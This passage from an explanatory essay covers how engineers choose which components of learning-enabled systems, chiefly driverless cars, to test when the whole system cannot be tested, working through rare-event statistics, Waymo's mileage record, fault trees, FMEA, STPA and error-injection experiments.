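# Choosing which components of a learning-enabled system to study when the whole system cannot be tested

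## Why a system with learned parts often cannot be tested whole

A learning-enabled system is a machine or program with at least one part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Driverless cars are the familiar example, and the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) also names medical imaging, traffic control and avionics. Each trained part, together with the processing needed to run it, is a learning-enabled component. The people who build or license such a system want to know its end-to-end safety, meaning the safety of the complete system in its environment, from sensor input to physical effect. Often they cannot measure this by running the complete system and counting what goes wrong, or the results would arrive years after the decision to deploy. Engineers therefore test some of the parts and use the results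 to reason about the safety of the whole.

The National Academies committee defines harm as injury or damage to people, property or the environment, and risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how bad it is. A system counts as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that setting, even if some risk remains. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as failing to brake for a person in the road, who may still jump clear. The safety target is the highest acceptable rate or probability of a hazard for the whole system.

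### The parts of a driverless car

A typical driverless car passes information down a chain:

sensors → perception → prediction → planning → control → motion of the car → back to the sensors

| Stage | What it does | Learned? | An error that could matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the surroundings | No | Glare hides a pedestrian from a camera |
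| Perception | Turns the recordings into a list of objects with positions and speeds | Yes | The software takes a pedestrian for a pole |
| Prediction | Estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds | Usually | The software expects the pedestrian to wait at the kerb |
| Planning | Chooses a path and a speed | Often in part | The chosen path passes too close |
| Control | Turns the path into steering and braking commands | Usually not | The car brakes too late |

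Real designs differ, and some merge several stages into one network. The arrow back to the sensors matters for testing because only some tests include that feedback. In an offline test, engineers run the perception software alone on stored images and score its output. In a closed-loop test, they run it inside the car or a simulator, so a late detection leads to late braking and the next image shows the pedestrian closer.

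An error in one component does not always create a hazard. Nothing happens if perception misses a pedestrian on the far pavement, but if it misses the same pedestrian for two seconds on a crossing, someone may die unless the radar detects what the camera missed. This overlap is one reason to use several types of sensor, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) states that cameras "aren't enough". But overlap helps only when the sensors fail at different times, and heavy fog can degrade cameras and lidar together, so engineers call it a common cause.

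### The arithmetic of rare events

Testing the whole car is hard because serious harm is rare, tests are dangerous, every software update weakens the evidence from earlier tests, and the tester may not have the complete system.

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, where a trial might be a mile or a flight, and suppose the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the true failure probability is below p needs a clean run so long that a system as bad as p would manage it at most 5% of the time:

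(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The 3 is −ln(0.05) ≈ 2.996, rounded up, and ln(1 − p) is approximately −p for small p. Bounding the failure rate at one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and bounding it at one in 100 million takes about 300 million.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety on American roads. Crashes on those roads killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

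That mileage is enough only if no one dies during the test. A single death raises the requirement from about 3/p to about 4.7/p, or about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of only bounding it, means driving until about 96 deaths have occurred, which Kalra and Paddock estimate would take the same hundred cars 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Showing that a car is ten times safer than the average human driver takes ten times as many miles as showing that it is equally safe.

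Whether whole-system testing works therefore depends on the target rate. Reported injuries occur at 77 per 100 million miles, about seventy times as often as deaths, and under 4 million miles without an injury would bound that rate, which is well within a test fleet's reach. For commercial jets, the National Academies committee cites a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights in 2022. By the 3/p rule, bounding that risk would take about 27 million flights.

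The formula also has a condition that is easy to forget, which is that p must stay put. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write the failure probability of a neural network as a weighted sum, and the same form serves for a whole car:

p = Σ O(x) · fail(x)

The sum runs over every situation x that the system can meet. O(x) is the probability of meeting x, and fail(x) is 1 if the system fails there and 0 otherwise. A software change alters fail(x), while a move to a new city or a hard winter alters O(x). Engineers limit changes in O(x) by declaring an operational design domain, which specifies the roads, weather and speeds in which the system is meant to work, but the mix of situations inside that domain can still shift.

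### What 271 million driverless miles settle

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, has now driven more miles without a human driver than the 275 million in RAND's 2016 calculation. It reports 271.3 million such miles through June 2026. 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026) reports that, according to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, the total had passed 300 million by late October.

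Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to support fairly firm conclusions about injuries. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The published figures work out to about 3 such crashes, compared with 58 predicted from the human rate, a difference far too large to be chance. Outside researchers also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than people. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, compared crash reports from 2021 to 2024 after removing hundreds of redundant records, as IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

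Waymo says that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes and does not report them separately. Driving past 275 million miles does not change this, because the RAND figure assumes no deaths, and whether a record meets that condition depends on which deaths are counted. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) describes a man in Dallas who died in August 2026 after another car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's published comparisons ignore fault, and under that rule such a death counts against the fleet, though a rule that counted only deaths the software caused might exclude it.

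The benchmark fits badly too. The figure of 1.09 covers every kind of road and vehicle in the country, including motorcycles, while Waymo compares itself with human drivers on surface streets in a few cities with little snow. The figure also counts deaths, and a car without passengers has fewer people in it who could die. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found in state data for the third quarter of 2026 that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger.

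Crash statistics also miss some hazards. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that on 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101, and another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. No one was hurt and there were no collisions. Waymo had made corrections after similar incidents in May, but the department said the cars kept entering construction zones. Waymo had an excellent crash record on city streets, but more driving there would not have exposed the freeway problem.

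### Updates, danger and access

The 271 million miles also come from more than one system. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, reasonably, because splitting them would leave too little data for each. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to the software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from the old miles. Such changes are a problem because the RAND inference assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used", as Lorenzo Strigini wrote on a system-safety mailing list, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*.

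Freezing the software would restore the invariance, but it would take too long. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports a total of a little over 220 million miles at the end of March 2026, so the fleet added about 50 million in the next three months. At that pace, a single release would have to stay unchanged for about sixteen months to collect 275 million miles. No developer would or should leave known faults in place that long, and the result would come too late to inform the decision to release. A contributor to the same *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* thread compared this with airliners, where regulators can see in retrospect that most types have had few accidents, but must answer the hard question of whether a new type will at certification.

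Some evidence from before a change surely still applies. If a developer changes only the route-planning software, the camera tests still have value. Deciding how much of the evidence still applies requires an argument about which components changed and what depends on them, which is already an argument from parts to whole. That argument is harder to make for learned parts, because retraining a network to fix one fault can change its output on inputs unrelated to the fault.

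Danger also limits testing. Testers may not send pedestrians in front of a moving car to see whether it stops. On public roads, developers usually put a trained operator behind the wheel, ready to take over, and afterwards estimate what the car would have done alone, as Kalra and Paddock describe. This is the right practice, but it means that the most informative moments of the test are estimated rather than observed. Simulation removes the danger. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and ran its software in them. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The reliability of such results depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces sensors and other road users.

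Kalra and Paddock contrast whole cars with ordinary car parts. A curtain air bag does a simple job under conditions that a laboratory can recreate, so engineers measure its inflation time and fill capacity across a range of temperatures and then confirm the result in crash tests. Component tests also cost much less than whole-system tests. But Bensalem and colleagues point out that failures in learned models, such as perception networks, are easy to find, and that these models lack the full specification that engineers use to check conventional parts.

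The most obvious obstacle is lack of access to the whole system. Anyone can download Waymo's crash lists and mileage and recompute the rates, but those files record only outcomes, and Waymo keeps the software that produced them. Waymo also decides internally when a release is ready, using its own criteria and a safety case, which is a structured written argument that the system is safe enough for its use. A firm that supplies only a perception module may be no more able to test the whole system than an outsider, since it may never see the planner that will act on the module's output.

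### What the National Science Foundation required

The access problem is most severe for university researchers, and a US National Science Foundation (NSF) funding programme had to account for it. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for proposals in partnership with the funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, offered $20 million over two years to universities and non-profit organisations. NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked any of four required labelled sections.

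- "Components" described the parts of the system and gave reasons why they were appropriate for the system under study.
- "Rationale" set out in plain language a precise notion of end-to-end safety, mathematical (with error bounds) or empirical, and explained why it was critical to the system.
- "Safety Plan" named the environmental assumptions under which the safety properties hold, along with techniques for establishing how far the system has them.
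- "Validation" planned the checks on those techniques, through simulation, prototypes and integration with actual systems, which could be sub-scale ones.

The larger grants, from $800,001 to $1.5 million, required experiments on an actual learning-enabled system. NSF also ruled out proposals that would raise safety mainly as a by-product of better accuracy on standard tasks, such as improving a pedestrian detector's test score. NSF later announced $10.9 million for eleven projects, including a University of Virginia framework that stress-tests driving software with rare but realistic scenarios.

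These demands are sensible, but they leave the hard step open. "Appropriate" is a weaker word than "critical", because a component can suit a study just by being convenient to test or by fitting a method the team already has. NSF also did not prescribe how to draw a conclusion about the whole system from a result about the chosen components.

### Four questions about any component study

Anyone who argues from tested parts to a safe whole has to answer four questions.

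1. *Where are the boundaries?* "Perception" could mean the neural network alone, or the network plus the camera, the image processing and the software that tracks objects from one frame to the next. If the boundary runs tightly around the network, a tracking fault falls outside the test.

2. *Which components are critical?* A component is critical if its errors, alone or combined with others, can raise the probability of a hazard by an amount that matters. In the car above, perception is an obvious candidate. The prediction software may matter just as much at a crossing and hardly at all on an empty road.

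3. *What rule combines component results?* Multiplying failure probabilities is one rule, and it goes wrong when fog makes two sensors fail together. Another is the assume-guarantee contract, a statement that a component guarantees certain outputs as long as its inputs meet stated assumptions. The National Academies committee treats the question whether a combination of different components is safe as a major part of verifying any complex system.

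4. *What covers the untested remainder?* The remainder consists of the components left out of the study plus the interactions that no component test exercises. Bensalem and colleagues warn that analysing a learned component in isolation may overlook exactly those interactions, and they pair it with analysis and testing of the system. A developer might also add a runtime monitor, a simpler component that checks the learned one during use and can override it, though the monitor then needs evidence of its own.

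## Hazard analysis: setting component boundaries and tracing accidents back to them

Hazard analysis is the stage of safety engineering in which engineers list the dangerous states a system could enter and trace each one back to its causes. They also decide at this stage what counts as a component and which components deserve the most testing. A badly placed boundary can lead them to focus their testing on the wrong thing.

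The analysis starts with the whole system. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, advise analysts to draw the system's outer boundary around whatever its designers have some control over. The engineers of a nuclear power plant cannot control the wind and may have no say over where the nearest city stands, so the hazard they work on is the release of radioactive material. Leveson and Thomas also advise against naming any component in the description of a hazard. For a vehicle, the hazard is failing to keep a safe distance from obstacles, and brake failure is one possible cause. An analyst who begins with the brakes may overlook the others. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, would start with an even wider system, the whole transport service, including roadside sensors and cloud systems, before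 assigning requirements to any vehicle or part.

### What belongs inside a component

A part of the system makes a good unit for testing if engineers can run it alone, judge its outputs right or wrong, and list the ways it can fail. Processing tightly coupled to that part should stay inside its boundary.

A pedestrian detector is easy to test offline by itself. A planner is harder to test this way because its inputs depend on its earlier decisions, so it needs at least a simple simulated car.

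The outputs are harder to judge. The National Academies committee points out that a conventional component has a written functional specification, while a learned one is specified by its training examples. In practice, a detection counts as "right" if it agrees with a human annotator's label, and annotators make mistakes. A forecast that a pedestrian has a 30% chance of stepping out cannot be right or wrong on a single encounter. Engineers can only check, over many encounters, whether pedestrians with that forecast step out about 30% of the time. The numbers passed between two layers of a neural network usually have no correct value that anyone could state, so the gap between layers is a poor place for a boundary.

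The coupling rule settles most disputes about which processing around the network belongs to the component. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) defines a learned component as one or more trained models, their hardware and software, and the processing before and after them that they need to run. In an aircraft system that reads runway signs, Pai therefore counts the step that confirms a sign over several images as part of the detector, though an earlier analysis had put it in the braking controller. The choice of boundary changes what counts as an error. If a car's detector misses a pedestrian in one frame and the tracking software fills the gap, the component has failed only if it is defined as the network without the tracker.

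In the typical vehicle design that the National Academies committee reproduces, the perception subsystem contains eight computer-vision components, which feed fusion and mapping modules that may also be trained. Eight small components are easier to test than one large one, and failures are easier to locate, but each extra boundary adds a connection that component tests don't cover. Some newer driving systems consist of a single network with no designed boundaries and need other methods.

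### Failure mode and effects analysis

Once engineers have a list of components, the most direct way to use it is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They take each component in turn, list its failure modes, and work out what each would do to the next stage and then to the whole system. Usually they also rate how severe the effect is and note what might catch the failure in time. Here is part of such a worksheet for an invented car with a camera detector, a lidar detector and a predictor:

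| Component | Failure mode | Effect on the car | What might catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera detector | Misses a pedestrian | None, if the lidar detector works | Lidar detector |
| Camera detector | Reports a pedestrian who is not there | Needless hard braking, perhaps a rear-end crash | Disagreement with the lidar |
| Lidar detector | Places a pedestrian a metre too far to the side | Car passes too close | Camera detector |
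| Predictor | Expects a crossing pedestrian to wait | Car brakes too late | Nothing in this design |

The last row describes a single failure with no backup, which FMEA is good at finding. Engineers can fill in the table before anyone has trained a network or collected test data. But in each row the analyst considers one failure with everything else working, so the first row looks harmless, and nothing in the table prompts the analyst to consider what happens when both detectors miss the same person.

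Learned components pose another problem for this method, because one worksheet entry can cover failures that need different tests. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) lists false negatives and false positives among the known limitations of machine-learned perception, and both fit into a worksheet. But the entry "misses a pedestrian" covers both a detector that misses people at random and one that reliably misses wheelchair users at dusk. A useful worksheet for a learned component therefore splits each failure mode by the conditions that trigger it.

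### Fault trees and Birnbaum importance

Fault tree analysis runs in the opposite direction. Engineers write the hazard at the top, ask what could directly cause it, and repeat the question for each cause until they reach events whose probability they can measure. They join causes with an OR gate if any one of them is enough and with an AND gate if all must happen together. Suppose the invented car meets a pedestrian, and the hazard is that it fails to brake in time:

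hazard = (camera misses AND lidar misses) OR predictor errs

Let the camera detector miss a pedestrian with probability 0.01, the lidar detector with probability 0.02, and let the predictor err with probability 0.001. If these events are independent, the detectors both miss with probability 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. The hazard probability is then

P = 1 − (1 − 0.0002)(1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.0012

or about one encounter in 830.

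To find out which component matters most, engineers can calculate each one's Birnbaum importance, named after the statistician Z. W. Birnbaum. It is the change in hazard probability per unit change in the component's failure probability:

I = ∂P/∂p = P(hazard if the component fails) − P(hazard if it works)

The two forms agree when failures are independent, because P is then linear in each failure probability. The camera's importance is about 0.02, the lidar's miss rate, because a camera miss matters only when the lidar also misses.

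| Component | Failure probability | Birnbaum importance | Drop in hazard probability if its failures halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera detector | 0.01 | about 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Lidar detector | 0.02 | about 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Predictor | 0.001 | about 1 | 0.0005 |

The predictor has the lowest error rate of the three components but causes more than 80% of the risk. A team that ranked components by their test scores would study the lidar detector first and the predictor last. Even if both detectors were perfect, the hazard probability would still be 0.001.

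Birnbaum importance is useful for deciding what to improve or test, but the values do not add up to the total risk, so they are awkward for dividing a safety target among components. *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses the Shapley value to divide system-level requirements among perception components. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is the average of what a member adds to a group over every order in which the members could join. For the hazard probability in the pedestrian example, this method would assign about 0.001 to the predictor and 0.0001 to each detector, which adds up to the total of 0.0012.

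Any error in the tree carries over into both calculations. If the car also has an emergency braking system that the analyst left out, the predictor's actual importance is far below 1.

### Fog, and other common causes

If fog blinds both detectors at once in one encounter in 1,000, the probability that both miss rises from 0.0002 to about 0.0012, and the hazard probability rises to about 0.0022. The detectors then account for over half the risk, although neither performs worse in clear air.

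This is very hard to see in component scores. Adding the fog raises the camera's overall miss rate from 1% to 1.1% and the lidar's from 2% to 2.1%, changes a tester could easily attribute to noise. Multiplying the new rates gives a joint miss rate of about 0.00023, about a fifth of the true figure. The Birnbaum importance of each detector also stays close to its old value, because improving the camera in clear air doesn't reduce misses in fog. The analyst has to add fog to the tree as a separate event, and its importance is then close to 1.

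To measure such an effect, testers need to run both detectors on the same encounters and count how often they miss together. Separate test sets for the camera and the lidar, however large, cannot provide that count. Bloomfield and colleagues likewise advise engineers not to assume that failures are independent and to look at how they correlate, using experimental data where possible.

A safeguard can fail from the same cause as the problem it is meant to handle. Leveson and Thomas describe an airliner whose battery manufacturer had calculated that cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system to clear smoke after a battery malfunction, but the malfunction shut down the unit that powered that system, so its valves could not move.

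Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, use a fault tree to link weather and light to a possible accident in automated valet parking. The driver leaves the car at a drop-off point, a planner chooses a path to a free space, a path follower steers along it, and an emergency brake acts when a neural-network object detector reports an obstacle too close. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance start from the hazard of hitting a pedestrian hidden by other objects, write out the chain of events, build the tree with AND and OR gates, and attach operating conditions to the events at the bottom. Rain, fog, snow, lighting, sun angle and road curvature affect detection, and a wet or snow-covered surface affects braking.

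The branches of such a tree are not independent, because some of the listed conditions affect more than one branch. The car's speed appears under detection, braking and the collision itself. Rain can make the detector less reliable and lengthen the stopping distance at the same time.

They then turn the conditions into measurable bands, such as five grades of fog from visibility above 1,610 metres down to below 60. The bands feed into a Bayesian network, a graph of linked probabilities, which estimates during driving how far to trust the detector. For someone choosing tests, the bands are probably the most useful result, because they show which conditions need their own detector scores. The limits the method learned from simulation look less dependable. As printed, one rule puts every speed above 43.79 km/h outside the permitted conditions, while another, for the same light, fog and sun angle,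 permits speeds above 56.64 km/h when the rain is light enough. The rules therefore contradict each other for a car doing 60 km/h in light rain.

### Accidents in which no component fails

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that fault trees and FMEA miss a class of accidents. Both methods divide a system into parts, look for failures in each part, and combine the results. According to Leveson and Thomas, that works only if the components operate independently, behave the same alone as they do in the whole, are not involved in feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and interact in ways that an analyst can examine two components at a time. These assumptions held well enough for older electromechanical machines. A driverless car violates at least the feedback assumption, because its braking changes the next image its camera records.

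The loss of the Mars Polar Lander is one example. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs also produced false signals in those sensors. Engineers knew this would happen, but nobody had included it in the software requirements. The software registered a landing and cut the engines while the craft was still 40 metres up. The craft was lost even though the sensors behaved as expected and the software met its requirements.

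In 2012, a Tupolev airliner landed softly in a crosswind at Moscow, so the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. The software was designed to prevent pilots from deploying the thrust reversers in the air, so it blocked them. The pilots, expecting the reversers to deploy as usual, applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft instead accelerated and hit a highway embankment.

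Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem. It has four steps, applied here to the invented car.

1. *Define the purpose.* The team names the losses it wants to prevent, such as a death, then the hazards that lead to them and the constraints that rule the hazards out. Here the constraint is that the car must keep a safe distance from people.
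2. *Draw the control structure.* This is a diagram of who or what controls what, and through which commands and feedback. The planner commands the brakes, and the cameras, detectors and predictor supply its feedback.
3. *Find the unsafe control actions.* For each command the team asks when giving it, withholding it, mistiming it or stopping it too soon would lead to a hazard. One answer is that the planner gives no brake command while a pedestrian is in the car's path.
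4. *Write the scenarios that could produce them.* Perhaps the detector takes 0.4 seconds per image in a crowded street, which its own specification allows, while the planner's designers assumed that positions were never more than 0.1 seconds old. The car would then plan around a place the pedestrian has already left.

Nothing has failed in that scenario, so an analyst filling in a failure worksheet would have no obvious row for it. The scenario also gives testers a requirement on the connection between two components and a test case in a crowded street. STPA does not show how often the scenario will happen or whether it matters more than a missed detection. It also gives little information about which images a network will get wrong, so a team still needs component tests for that. Learning to word an STPA analysis takes practice too. *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative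 Robot*, a critical review of the method on one mobile and one collaborative robot, stresses the importance of correct vocabulary and notes that practical guidance is hard to find.

### How strong the evidence for STPA is

Leveson and Thomas state that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more. The most substantial test by outsiders is probably the one in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). About 20 FAA specialists, with others from NASA and from European, Brazilian and international aviation bodies, learned the method and applied it to real systems that had already been through the standard process. They found design flaws that the earlier teams had missed. The organisers then compared the findings with safety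 problems from operation that neither the participants nor the earlier teams had known about.

That is a reasonable design, and the participants were regulators with no obvious reason to favor the method. But a second team often finds something new whatever method it uses, and the project did not have a second team repeat the standard process for comparison. The main results are survey answers, and the project did not attempt a full certification. John Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook. Most participants believed STPA would have caught the problems behind the Boeing 737 MAX accidents more reliably than current practice, but they formed that view after the causes were public.

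In the mailing-list discussion *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, Squair (2014) pointed out that one of Leveson's comparisons used the worked example from ARP 4761, the aviation industry's safety assessment guideline, and that others had already found problems with that example. Squair still agreed with Leveson that the guideline concentrates too much on failure. Another contributor recalled that the computer scientist Daniel Jackson had used Alloy, a formal modelling tool, to find problems that STPA had missed in an example from Leveson's own book. The claim that STPA finds everything is therefore too strong, but there is better support, including the Mars and Moscow cases, for the claim that it finds interactions which failure-based methods tend to miss.

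### The case for giving components numerical targets

Many engineers accept that such accidents happen but still assign safety targets to components. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe the usual procedure, in which engineers analyse how each learned component could contribute to the system's hazards and derive a separate set of safety requirements for it. *Assessing the Safety of Environment Perception in Automated Driving Vehicles* (2020) proposes doing this down to individual sensors. In aviation, as Pai explains, engineers set a safety target for each hazard according to its severity, for example one in a thousand per flight hour for a minor hazard. They use a fault tree to divide the target among components, then work back up the tree to check that the components together still meet it.

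Much of the disagreement is about whether software can have a failure probability. Leveson and Thomas argue that only random failures can be assigned probabilities, and that software failures are not random. A program with a bug makes the same mistake every time it gets the same input. Civil aviation guidelines partly follow this view. They avoid failure probabilities for conventional software and require a stricter development process where an error would have worse consequences.

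Pai accepts that a trained network which has stopped learning is deterministic in this way. But its inputs are random, so it still has a failure probability, which is how often it receives an input that it gets wrong. This probability is the weighted sum of Bensalem and colleagues. Pai also defines failure broadly enough to include common causes, unwanted interactions and errors in requirements, which resolves part of the disagreement over whether anything "failed" on the way to Mars.

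This reply works well for a detector whose outputs can be marked right or wrong and whose inputs arrive with known frequencies, but it does not help with a requirement that nobody wrote. Calling the Mars Polar Lander's missing requirement a failure would not have given anyone a probability to put in the fault tree before launch. In slides published by MIT (2024), Leveson warns that engineers cannot simply attach numbers to STPA scenarios, and asks whether a bad number is worse than none. Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that the older tools' assumptions about what causes accidents are "no longer complete", which is a milder criticism than calling the tools useless.

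A team can combine the two approaches by using STPA to find scenarios, putting those with measurable frequencies into a fault tree, and listing the others beside the tree's total probability. That total leaves out the listed scenarios and any the team did not find, so the true probability is likely to be higher. Reporting the total without the list would mislead whoever has to approve the system.

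Car makers already work partly in this way. The standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise in a vehicle with no fault. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) applies the standard's model of cause and effect to neural networks. A triggering condition, such as a low sun, leads to a wrong network output, which leads to hazardous behaviour. Engineers can estimate how often each step occurs without claiming that any part broke.

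Including such hazards can change which components look critical. Car engineers use the label QM ("quality management") for parts that need only ordinary quality control because their failure would not normally endanger anyone. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) uses case studies of perception software to argue that learned components with this label can still contribute to hazards and need a fresh assessment. A QM label is therefore a weak reason for leaving a learned component out of a study.

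### A design assessment of Apollo

Few companies publish the hazard analyses of their products, but outsiders can analyse open-source software. *Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022) assesses the perception system in Apollo 7.0, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. The paper examines whether the system's design was fit for one 3.4-kilometre stretch of the A270, a Dutch highway.

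The assessors first described the stretch of road and the conditions on it. They then identified hazards and turned them into safety goals for the whole vehicle, each with a risk level, and used fault trees to translate those into goals for individual components. They derived 58 safety requirements from the component goals, some for conventional software and some specific to machine learning, and searched Apollo's published material for design decisions that met each one. They judged that the design fulfilled 38 of the 58.

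The design therefore did not adequately address a third of the requirements, which is a lot for such a short and orderly stretch of road. The other 38 verdicts are weaker evidence than they may sound, because they confirm that the design contains a suitable provision but do not measure how well the trained networks carry it out on the road. This kind of assessment is most useful for choosing what to test next, since it needs no vehicle and leaves a traceable path from each hazard to a component. The results apply only to the A270, because city streets have different hazards and the same fault trees would give the components a different order of importance there.

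### Whether independent analysts agree

All these methods depend on people to think of hazards, so it matters whether two competent teams would produce the same list. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) compares the hazards identified by two contractors competing to supply the UK Ministry of Defence with equipment for a land vehicle. Both worked from the same user requirements and under the same safety standard, their analysts had similar experience, and they spent almost the same time on the early safety work (344 and 350 hours). Independent safety auditors matched the two lists midway through the assessment phase, and different auditors, who had not seen the first results, did so again at the end.

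| | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | Found by both | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway | 46 | 40 | 22 | 64 |
| Midway, without features later dropped | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 |

Midway through, the teams shared only about a third of the hazards that either had found. For example, only the first contractor listed excessive vibration, and only the second listed inadequate ventilation. By the end they shared about three quarters. Some of the difference arose because the two designs were not identical. The equipment was also not a learned system, and the unfamiliar failure modes of learned systems might well make agreement worse.

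Caseley and colleagues also estimated how many hazards both teams had missed, by a method that biologists use to count animals. If two independent searches find N₁ and N₂ hazards and share N₁₂, the estimated total is

N = N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂ = 40 × 41 / 35 ≈ 46.9

The teams had found 46 hazards between them, so the formula's estimate is that about one was still missing and that each team alone had found 85% to 88% of the total. These estimates are probably optimistic, because the formula assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find, whereas two teams with similar training will tend to find the same obvious hazards and miss the same obscure ones. The National Academies committee recommends having several teams write requirements independently and treats good agreement as an important sign that the requirements are valid. Similar teams may also agree because they missed the same things, so agreement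 would be more convincing between teams with different backgrounds.

Analysts who agree on a list may still draw different fault trees. The contributor who cited Jackson's work also described several well-known specialists who drew different fault trees for the same textbook pressure vessel, and the later versions were more complete than the original.

Severity ratings also varied. The two contractors gave the same rating to 23 (66%) of the 35 hazards that both found. Their ratings differed by one grade for seven hazards and by two for three. For the other two, one contractor rated the hazard negligible and the other rated it catastrophic. Design differences explained most of the gaps, such as more toxic materials in one of the products. *Towards increased reliability by objectification of hazard analysis* describes a similar problem with the ratings that car engineers give for severity,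 exposure and controllability (how easily someone could still avoid the harm). It proposes written rules for each rating, which international safety experts tried out in a workshop. Because such ratings determine how much scrutiny a component gets, a team choosing what to test would benefit from having a second group rate the hazards separately and looking hardest at the components on which the two groups disagree.

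## Experiments that put errors into one component and watch the whole system

A fault tree ranks components correctly only if the analyst drew the tree correctly. Engineers can check parts of the tree by running the complete software, interfering with one component's output, and seeing whether the machine still behaves safely. For cars, they usually do this in a simulator, because useful experiments of this kind cause crashes.

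### Adding errors and taking them away

In error injection, testers corrupt a component's output, for example by deleting a detected pedestrian, and count how many more hazards follow. In perfect-output substitution, they run the system with its usual mistakes, then replace one component's output with the correct answer and count how many hazards disappear. The simulator can supply the correct answer because it placed every object in the scene.

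The two designs estimate different quantities. If H is the hazard and do(…) marks a deliberate intervention, they are:

effect of injection = P(H | do(component errs)) − P(H | no intervention)

effect of substitution = P(H | no intervention) − P(H | do(component is perfect))

Injection measures how much damage an error does once it happens, much as Birnbaum importance does in a fault tree. Substitution also reflects how often the component errs. In the invented car with two detectors and a predictor, forcing the camera to miss a pedestrian raises the hazard probability from 0.0012 to about 0.021, but replacing the camera with a perfect one lowers it by only 0.0002. A developer deciding what to improve needs the substitution result. The injection result is more useful when nobody knows the component's error rate, or when a software update is about to change it.

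Testers usually alter one component at a time, so both injection and substitution miss combinations of errors. Injection, like a failure worksheet, misses the case where two detectors fail together, because deleting one detector's output has no effect while the other still works. Substitution misleads when two errors occur in the same run and either alone could have caused the crash. Correcting one leaves the other in place, so neither component appears responsible.

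Testing every combination of components soon becomes impractical. The eight computer-vision components in the National Academies committee's typical design form 28 pairs, and 255 combinations of one or more. The best combinations to test are probably those of components whose errors share a common cause, such as fog.

### Missed detections that the rest of the system absorbs

Many component errors do no harm because a later stage makes up for them. *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) studies this in software that tracks a vehicle through aerial images. Each image covers about 35 square kilometres, a new one arrives every 0.8 seconds, and a vehicle takes up less than 10 by 10 pixels. One neural network decides whether a small patch contains a moving vehicle, and another locates the vehicles in patches that may contain several. A Kalman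 filter, a standard method for estimating an object's position from noisy measurements, predicts where the tracked vehicle will be and accepts the nearest detection if it is close enough. Otherwise, the filter uses its prediction and searches a wider area in the next image.

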